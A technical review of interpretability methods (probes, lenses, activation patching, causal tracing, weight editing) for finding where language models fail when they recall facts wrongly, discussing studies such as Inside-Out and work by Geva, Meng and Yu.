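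Adding a known signal to the hidden states can show whether a probe is able to detect it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applies this control to a model's written reasoning. A probe couldn't find the final answer at certain points in the reasoning, so the researchers added a known answer signal to the hidden states there and confirmed that the probe detected it. They also tried probes of increasing size, up to 6.3 million parameters. The control shows that the probe can detect a signal in the direction where they added it, but the model may represent the answer in some other way.

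A diagnosis of lookup failure is therefore always provisional, because the only possible evidence for it is that no decoder tried so far has found the value.

### How facts become readable with depth

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, using models for which they knew exactly which facts had been in the training data. A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. Their models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times.

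The facts came from synthetic biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer, major and birth date. The researchers drew these values at random, independently of the names, so no decoder could predict a birth city from how a name sounds. They trained the models on 95% of the people and the decoders on part of that group. As a result, 35% of all the people were in the models' training data but not the decoders', and 5% were in neither.

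They measured how well a decoder predicts the right value after loop t in "readable bits":

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

The decoder's score is H₀ − CE, where H₀ is log₂ of the number of possible values and CE is the decoder's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right value. With 200 possible birth cities, H₀ is 7.64 bits. A decoder that spreads its probability evenly over the cities scores 0, and one that always gives the right city a probability of one half scores 6.64. A decoder scores below 0 if it favors wrong cities so strongly that the right city always gets a probability below 1/200.

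Massoli and colleagues used two decoders. The first, which they call the "native readout", is the logit lens. The second is a tuned lens with the usual learned matrix and vector for each loop, but they trained it on the correct answers instead of the model's final output, so its results are best interpreted as those of a value probe.

The table gives the tuned lens's results for people who were not in its training data, averaged over the five attributes and five training runs.

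| People in the training data | Bits after loop 1 of 4 | Bits after loop 4 of 4 | Loops needed for 95% of the final score, 4-loop model | Loops needed for 95% of the final score, 8-loop model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.67 | 8.93 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 1.21 | 8.93 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | −0.11 | 8.93 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

The final scores are the same, but the facts become readable later when the model has more of them to store. Someone who tested the model with the most facts after only one loop would have found none of them and might have concluded that it had never learned them. A model with twice as many loops also takes nearly twice as many to reach the same point, so the fact alone doesn't determine how many loops are needed.

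The native readout gave much lower scores at shallow depths. After one loop in the models with 100,000 people, it scored between about −29 and −47 bits on the four attributes other than birth date. For birth city, a score of −40 means the right city got a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. By the last loop, the two decoders scored almost the same.

The gap between the tuned lens's score and the output layer's score reflects how poorly the output layer suits the states of early loops. Massoli and colleagues warn against treating this gap as a direct measure of information missing from the vector, because both decoders receive the same vector. The tuned lens's score is also not an upper limit on what can be decoded, since a nonlinear decoder might recover more.

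The low native scores matter if the model is to answer early. Massoli and colleagues tested stopping at the first loop where the native readout gave its top answer a probability of at least one half. With 100,000 people, the models stopped after 1.2 or 1.3 loops on average and answered correctly only 4% of the time with a maximum of four loops and 1% with eight. When they ran all their loops, they answered about 80% correctly, so confidence at an intermediate depth is poor evidence that retrieval has finished.

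The lens passed the memorization test. At every depth, its scores on people it had not seen were within 0.71 bits of its scores on people in its training data, and by the last loop the difference had almost vanished. For people the model itself had never seen, the lens's score stayed below zero on every attribute at every depth. A weaker lens, with a correction matrix of rank 16, lowered some early scores by up to 2.1 bits, but the delay at higher loads remained. Massoli and colleagues caution that these controls don't rule out that fitting the lens contributes some information.

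They also looked at how the states cluster, without using a decoder. States for the same person clustered about equally strongly whether or not the model had ever seen that person, but states for people with the same right answer clustered only if the model had trained on those people. Decoding who a question is about therefore doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact, which is why splitting by subject matters.

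In ordinary transformers of this size, the facts appeared even later. An 11-layer single-pass model trained on facts about 100,000 people reached half of its final lens score only 92% of the way through its layers. A search that stopped at 90% of the depth, as Ruscio and Thompson's does, would have missed more than half of the readable information in such a model. These results from tiny models don't establish whether full-size models retrieve facts so late.

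The delay also depends on training. The main models received feedback only on their answers after the last loop. In models trained with feedback and a separate normalization at every loop, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations tested. A fact may therefore be unreadable at some depth only because training never rewarded the model for making it readable there.

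Another experiment used questions that chain several stored facts, such as finding one entity's partner and then that partner's partner. Trained probes identified the intermediate entities in the right order over successive loops, but the model's own readout at the answer position ranked the earlier ones first in at most 6.7% of chains. The researchers then took the part of a state that lay along the directions the probes used to identify the entity and replaced it with the same part of a state from another question. On ten-step chains, doing this at loops two to five made the final answer follow the substitute in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for equally large changes along random directions, so the model was using the decoded information, at least in this experiment.

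### Scoring a proposed answer

The decoders described so far are used to look for the value itself. A correctness probe instead estimates whether a proposed answer is right. The model processes the question together with the proposed answer, and the probe converts the resulting hidden state into a single score.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues applied such probes to the hidden states at the answer's tokens and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose among 30 answers sampled from the model. Earlier, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues located attention heads whose activity relates to truthfulness and shifted those heads' activations in a truthful direction during generation.

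Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this line of work into a definition. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible but incorrect answer ã. Given some scoring method S, the model's knowledge of the answer is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. The scoring method can be external, using only the probabilities of output tokens, or internal, using hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

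The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They avoided questions about capitals, which are easy to guess because there are only about 200. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong.

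The internal method was a linear probe trained on questions the model had answered correctly, with each correct answer paired with a wrong answer to the same question. This was meant to keep the probe from learning just which questions the model could answer. The external methods were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

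One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter test, which also required that no other correct answer had appeared and that the reference answer's generation probability was below 1%.

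These answers limit how much sampling more can help. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

### Whether the signal requires a probe

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, 1,200 times in all. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, meaning that a randomly chosen valid case would score higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time. Guessing would give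 an AUC of 0.5.

But the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" achieved 0.887 without a probe. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive in every case, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over this difference shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

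This mechanism can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so a constant bias towards "correct" wouldn't change their order. Gekhman and colleagues also included P(True), which uses the same kind of output score. Ties might account for a little of the gap, since K counts a tie as a mistake. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score.

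Another objection from Villuri and colleagues is stronger here. When models had to write out a conclusion, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, often predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. In a 4-billion-parameter model, under strict marking, the text features had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the text alone.

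Short names offer fewer such clues. Still, many reference answers in *Inside-Out* came from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model, and the two sources may differ in form. A baseline given only the text of the candidates would test this. Another shortcut, favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability, can't explain the most striking cases, because it would rank answers that the model never generated at the bottom.

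A correctness probe may also pick up features of the question instead of the answer. Obscure questions are harder, and any model can detect signs of obscurity. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes training a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If this probe does as well as one trained on the answering model's own states, the signal may come from features of the question that are available to any model. Ranking several answers to one question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes much of this problem because the question stays the same.

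Villuri and colleagues tested logic and navigation puzzles, not stored facts, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Even on these puzzles, some of the signal was available only from the models' internals. The probe's average advantage was tiny, but it can still matter for errors, since the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly.

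### Recognizing an answer and computing it

Even if the signal in *Inside-Out* is genuine, it comes from a different forward pass than the one that failed. The proposed answer can start a new lookup, like the first-token cue in Sok and colleagues' test. Given "Canberra", the model can retrieve that Canberra is a capital and lies in Australia, even when the key "capital of Australia" returns "Sydney".

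The 40% figure is the gap between the probe and P(True), which was the best external method in every case. Both receive the proposed answer, so the figure compares two ways of recognizing an answer, one from hidden states and one from what the model outputs when asked to check it. It doesn't measure how often the model computed the right answer but failed to output it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) also measured recognition. Its method presents the right answer among decoys and uses the model's internal states to find the candidate it recognizes. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for facts the models knew, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for facts they didn't know and 0.25 for guessing. After unlearning, a procedure that removes a fact from a model, recognition fell to the level of unknown facts. This is good evidence that recognition depends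 on what the weights store, but here too the right answer was in the prompt.

Gekhman and colleagues studied knowledge in a model's parameters, and their results support the claim that models store facts they hardly ever generate. The 7.2% of questions whose answers were ranked perfectly but not generated could include lookup failures, selection failures and output failures. Separating these would require running a value decoder on the original question, before any candidate answer appears, at both the subject and the answer position.

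## Testing by intervention which stage failed

Even if a decoder can recover a value from a hidden state, the value may have no effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that receives a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

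A probe on h₁ would recover x perfectly, but h₁ has zero weight in the output, so changing it has no effect. The network uses the copy of x in h₃. Probing can't show which copy the network uses, because the two are identical, but overwriting each in turn does.

"Canberra" in the state at the colon could be like h₁ or like h₃. To find out which, researchers change a state during a forward pass and see how the output responds. They can also use these interventions to look for the stage where an answer went wrong, although this takes more care.

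### Patching, ablating and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Researchers run the model on a donor prompt and save an activation, such as the hidden state at one position and layer or the output of one attention head. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the corresponding activation with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

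To study errors, researchers should use a successful run as the donor and a failed one as the recipient. Ruscio and Thompson took their donors from other phrasings of the same question, while Yu and colleagues made theirs by adding noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer. If a patch repairs the error, the steps after it can produce "Canberra" from a good enough input, which suggests that the fault came before the patch. If the error remains, something is wrong after the patch or at a position it didn't cover. Moving the patch along the route from "Australia" to the colon can therefore narrow down where the fault is.

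A patch needs at least two controls. The first is a donor run about a different fact, such as one that correctly gave Paris as the capital of France. If that donor also raises Canberra's margin, the patch may be supplying something general, such as that the answer is a capital. The second is a patch of the same size in other layers, because replacing more components makes the run more like the donor wherever those components are. Ruscio and Thompson prefer to compare blocks of neighbouring layers. Picking components from random depths also changes how much of the later computation can change in response to the patch.

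Some patches always work, so their success can't show where the error arose. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the states at every position in a layer always reproduces the donor's output, provided the two prompts have the same length and aligned positions. Replacing the final state at the answer position does the same. In both cases, the rest of the computation depends only on the patched states.

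Ablation removes information. To remove what a state contains along a direction v of length 1, one subtracts that component and leaves the rest:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Researchers can also ablate a whole component by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on another prompt (resample ablation). When the model already answers "Sydney", an ablation can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the useful measure is the margin between "Sydney" and the correct answer.

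Ruscio and Thompson intervened on failures in which the right answer was readable with the logit lens in the middle layers. Removing the answer's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits. A change of the same size in a random direction altered the margin by less than 0.1 logits. The sizes have to match because a state usually has only a tiny component along a random direction, so removing just that component would be too weak a comparison. The result suggests that later layers were using the decodable information even though the model didn't output the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson say they still have to verify some of the older records they used to select these failures and layers.

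Steering adds a direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering shows how later layers respond to v, but not whether the model had computed v on its own. The controls should include a random direction of equal size and, ideally, the direction of another answer, such as Ottawa. Strength also matters because the model's response to a state outside its natural range may not reflect what it does with ordinary states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce such states, and mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

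### Causal tracing

The use of patching to locate factual recall goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
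2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' own standard deviation, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state, at one position and layer. The later layers then compute without further interference.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run (invented figures). The total effect of the corruption is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the indirect effect of the restored state is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

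Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. States near the top of the network at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token.

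A simpler explanation for the effect at the subject would be that a clean state at "Needle" only identifies the landmark again, after the noise has hidden it, and the lookup happens later. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restored states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference. This suggests that early states depend on later feed-forward layers for their effect, and that states from higher layers already include what those layers add. The difference between layers is better evidence for a lookup in the middle feed-forward layers than the size of the effect alone.

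Editing weights with a method called ROME also tests the idea. ROME treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. It adds an outer product to that matrix, chosen so that the subject's key returns a new value. One such edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

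Causal tracing starts from a correct answer and creates an artificial failure by obscuring the subject. But a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital received the word "Australia" intact. Tracing shows which states successful recall depends on, and natural errors could still arise at any of them.

### Editing success and location

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

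The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, even though editing methods can change facts successfully in layers 4–9.

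ROME may have worked too well for a fair test, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with four editing methods and five editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing contributed most clearly when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, the task most like tracing.

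According to Hase and colleagues, tracing still shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute, so a successful repair at that layer is weak evidence that the layer caused the error.

### Patches that activate unused paths

Researchers often want to patch one direction instead of a whole state, but doing so can mislead them in another way. In the network with h = (x, 0, x), Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. If x is 1 in the recipient and 5 in the donor, the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output, 2h₂ + h₃, becomes 5. The patch reproduces the donor's answer without changing h₃, the value the network normally uses. It turns part of the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into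 a change in h₂, which is always zero without the patch.

This pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires choosing between two names. Patching one learned direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores reduced the patch's effect to 13.5%.

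In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, learned directions could change answers, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but the effect again disappeared under both checks. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

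Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network gives the first objection some support, because after a suitable rotation of the hidden coordinates, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

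Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a comparison that avoids having to decide what counts as an illusion. Let Δ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along v has the effect

e(v) = (w · v)(v · Δ)

and patching the whole state has the effect w · Δ. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push back.

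With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of about −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this second kind of case.

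A training method that rewards bigger effects tends to find directions that change the output more than patching the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess at the final state, across fourteen models, by training the direction to match the whole-state effect instead. So if a learned direction turns "Sydney" into "Canberra", the natural check is to patch the whole state at the same place. If that does much less, most of the repair came from how the researcher found the direction.

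### Later layers that compensate

Conversely, ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less.

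They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score, and the total effect is the change in the score when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though ablating a layer also disrupts everything that depends on it. This suggests that later layers compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating individual attention heads in several models, though it was incomplete, noisy and varied from head to head.

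Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components follow the same rule before and after an ablation, rather than reacting to damage. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to Canberra's score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds (invented figures). Together they add 5 − 2 = 3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The neuron seems to compensate for the missing head, but it is still subtracting 40% of the head's contribution, which is now zero.

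To test this, they varied the strength of an upstream signal, λ, instead of just removing it. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. If a later component follows a fixed rule, its contribution should lie on a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A downstream direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the upstream signal. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

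A component that switched on only after damage would probably not produce such lines. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. Judging a statement is also a different task from recalling a fact. On their account, replacing an activation with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt sets λ to different values, and two studies that ablate the same component can disagree for this reason alone.

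### Adding the right answer at the end

Suppose that "Sydney" scores 15.0 in two failed runs, while "Canberra" scores 3.0 in the first, a lookup failure, and 14.2 in the second, an output failure. We then add enough of Canberra's unembedding direction to the final state to raise the score of "Canberra" by 13, and assume for simplicity that Sydney's score stays the same. "Canberra" now scores 16.0 in the first run and 27.2 in the second, so the model prints it in both.

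The edit supplies the answer itself, so its success doesn't show which stage failed. The same is true of Ruscio and Thompson's edit to the final state. A random vector of the same length would probably repair neither run, but this control would show only that the edit's direction matters.

The size of the push needed to repair the error doesn't show which stage failed either. The output failure needs a push of just over 0.8 and the lookup failure needs more than 12, but a selection failure could also end with a gap of 0.8 if attention carried some of "Canberra" along with "Sydney". The push measures how far the correct answer trailed the wrong one at the end. Locating the fault requires finding a point on the route where a patch repairs the error and an earlier point where it doesn't.

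### Diagnosing one wrong answer

The table applies this reasoning to a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The patches come from a run in which the model answered another phrasing of the question correctly.

| Failure | Decoder at "Australia" | Decoder at the colon | Earliest patch that should repair the error | Ablation that should lower Canberra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
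| Lookup | No Canberra | No Canberra | The state at "Australia", after the layers that look up its attributes | None, since there is no Canberra signal to remove |
| Selection | Canberra | No Canberra | The attention outputs at the colon | Canberra's direction at "Australia", but only slightly, since attention carries little of it |
| Output | Canberra | Canberra | The outputs of the last layers at the colon | Canberra's direction at the colon, in the layers where a decoder finds it |

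The word "earliest" matters because a patch at the colon can also repair a lookup failure, by supplying a value that was never retrieved in the failed run. The method also requires a successful run to copy from. If the model never names Canberra under any phrasing, no such run exists, and it is hard to tell whether the fact is missing or is stored but not retrieved by any query.

Here are invented results for two failed runs, each starting with a margin of −0.8. A decoder finds "Canberra" only at "Australia" in run A, and at both positions in run B.

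| Intervention | Margin in run A | Margin in run B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Patch the state at "Australia" | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Patch the attention outputs at the colon | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Patch the outputs of the last layers at the colon | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Any of these patches, with a donor about France | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Ablate Canberra's direction at "Australia" | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Ablate Canberra's direction at the colon | −0.8 | −5.0 |
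| Change of equal size in a random direction | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Run A fits a selection failure. The value is present at "Australia", and substituting a better state there barely helps, but substituting better attention outputs at the colon repairs the error. Outputs from the donor about France don't repair it, so the repair depends on information about this particular fact.

Run B doesn't fit any row. The decoders and the ablation at the colon suggest an output failure, but patching the state at "Australia" repairs the error, as it would after a lookup failure. Both stages could have contributed to the error. Suppose the lookup gives Canberra an advantage of 4.2 over Sydney and the last layers subtract 5.0, leaving a margin of −0.8. In the donor run, the corresponding figures are 5.4 and 4.0. Using the donor's lookup raises the margin to 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4, and using the donor's last layers raises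 it to 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2, so either repair alone is enough to correct the answer.

A better decoder wouldn't resolve this, because we already know the value is present at both positions. The arithmetic also assumes that the last layers subtract the same amount whatever they receive, which counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues describe would make false. Even if the assumption holds, all we can conclude about run B is that its lookup was 1.2 weaker than the donor's and its last layers subtracted 1.0 more.

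## Recalling the attributes of the subject

To name Canberra as the capital of Australia, a model has to get from the word "Australia" to facts about Australia. Geva and colleagues call this step subject enrichment, the first of three in their account. Early feed-forward layers add the subject's attributes to its hidden state. Lookup failures begin at this step. Information about the relation then reaches the answer position (relation propagation), followed by the matching attribute (attribute extraction).

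### How the subject's state fills up

Geva and colleagues worked out the order of the steps by blocking attention on about 1,200 factual prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J. To stop the answer position from drawing on chosen earlier tokens, they set its attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer might still get through in the next.

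Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation's effect peaked earlier whether the prompt put the subject or the relation first. So the answer position already carries information about the relation when it draws on the subject.

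To see what the subject's state contained, they applied the logit lens, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words and word fragments. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the other positions they checked. The name alone accounted for some of it. Before the first layer, the share for the most informative token of the name already averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J.

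The early feed-forward layers added most of the rest. Zeroing their outputs over ten consecutive layers cut the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

This measure captures whether tokens are related to the subject, even if they aren't true of it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. Enrichment seems to bring up words associated with the subject, which may include the wrong answer.

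The right answer can also rank low in the subject's state and still be extracted. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at the answer position, and counted an extraction whenever the model's eventual answer ranked first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. At the moment of extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Feeding the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject's state reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, so attention depends on what the feed-forward layers have added.

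Attention may also do part of the lookup. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one attention head's weights alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Such a head could supply "Canberra" even if no decoder finds it at "Australia", so failing to decode the answer at the subject doesn't prove that the lookup as a whole failed.

### Sorting errors by whether the answer was recalled

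Yu and colleagues applied this account to wrong answers and describe their work as the first mechanistic explanation of factual errors in language models. They started with about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries from ParaRel, a dataset that phrases each fact in several ways, and kept to relations in which each subject has one right value. They took the highest-scoring capitalized token as the model's answer and counted it as wrong if the right answer didn't begin with that token.

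Under their sorting rule, an error counts as an answer extraction error if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer's feed-forward output at the subject. Otherwise, it counts as a knowledge enrichment error. The right answer met this 1% condition for the vast majority of the queries that the models answered correctly.

The last column of the table combines the error rate with the share of enrichment errors.

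| Model | Queries analysed | Wrong answers | Enrichment errors, share of wrong answers | Extraction errors, share of wrong answers | Enrichment errors, share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 50,682 | 50.3% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 11.1% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 41,387 | 75.2% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 32,477 | 73.4% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 49.4% |

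Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge than the other two models. But GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia. For this explanation to hold, Pythia would have to recall far more answers than GPT-J and then lose that advantage during extraction. This is possible, but the logit lens may instead work less well on GPT-J's feed-forward outputs. The models also weren't tested on the same set of questions, because Yu and colleagues dropped a query if none of a model's 50 most likely next tokens was capitalized.

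They then checked the two classes with activation patching. For each error, they added random noise to the subject's embeddings until the model favoured the right answer over the wrong one. They swapped one component's output at a time between the original and noisy runs and measured how far the balance between the two answers shifted. For enrichment errors, the most influential components were mostly early feed-forward layers acting on the subject. For extraction errors, they were mostly late attention layers acting at the last token of the prompt. If the 1% rule had split the errors arbitrarily, the results for the two classes should have been similar.

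Averaged over the three models, noise made the right answer beat the wrong one in 55% of attempts on extraction errors but only 14% on enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues think that in an extraction error, the model has probably already retrieved the right answer and is one step from choosing it.

Noise adds no information about Canberra, but it could still have produced this result by blurring the word "Australia" and weakening its association with Sydney. The subjects of extraction errors were much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than those of enrichment errors (1.69 compared with 0.81, measured as the dot product of the input embeddings), so noise had more to disrupt. The test also compares only two answers, so "Canberra" could overtake "Sydney" while both score below some third token.

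The entropy of the models' predictions was almost the same for enrichment errors (4.54) and extraction errors (4.76), so it is a poor way to tell the two classes apart, even though a model that recalled nothing ought to be less certain.

### How much the threshold decides

The shares in the table depend on a cutoff that Yu and colleagues chose. They report shares only for the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for Pythia and GPT-J. A stricter cutoff can only move errors from extraction to enrichment, and a looser one can only move them the other way.

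Taking the best rank over all layers makes the rule more lenient than it sounds. Llama-2 has 32 layers. If the right answer's rank were random and independent in each of them, it would reach the top 1% at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%

This shows that passing once in 32 attempts is weak evidence of recall, though it doesn't estimate how many errors the rule misclassified, because real layers aren't independent. A feed-forward layer that promotes place names in general could also lift "Canberra" into the top 320 without linking it to Australia. Decoys such as Ottawa and Nairobi would test for this, but the rule doesn't include any.

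Other weaknesses have the opposite effect and can make the method miss values the model has encoded. The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where most enrichment happens, and Yu and colleagues recommend the tuned lens for future work. Their rule also examines each feed-forward output separately. If ten layers each add a little of "Canberra", the running total may encode it clearly even though it doesn't rank highly in any single output.

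Geva and colleagues' average rank of 999.5 suggests that this matters, because it is outside the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary, yet attention extracted the answer every time. The two results are compatible because one concerns the whole hidden state and the other the best single feed-forward output, and because a few very poor ranks can dominate an average. Still, attention can evidently use a signal too weak for a top-1% rule to detect.

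Because errors can push the 77.9% figure for Llama-2 up or down, it is best treated as a rough indication that when the model answers wrongly, some trace of the right answer is often present at the subject. The figure gives little information about how strong that trace was.

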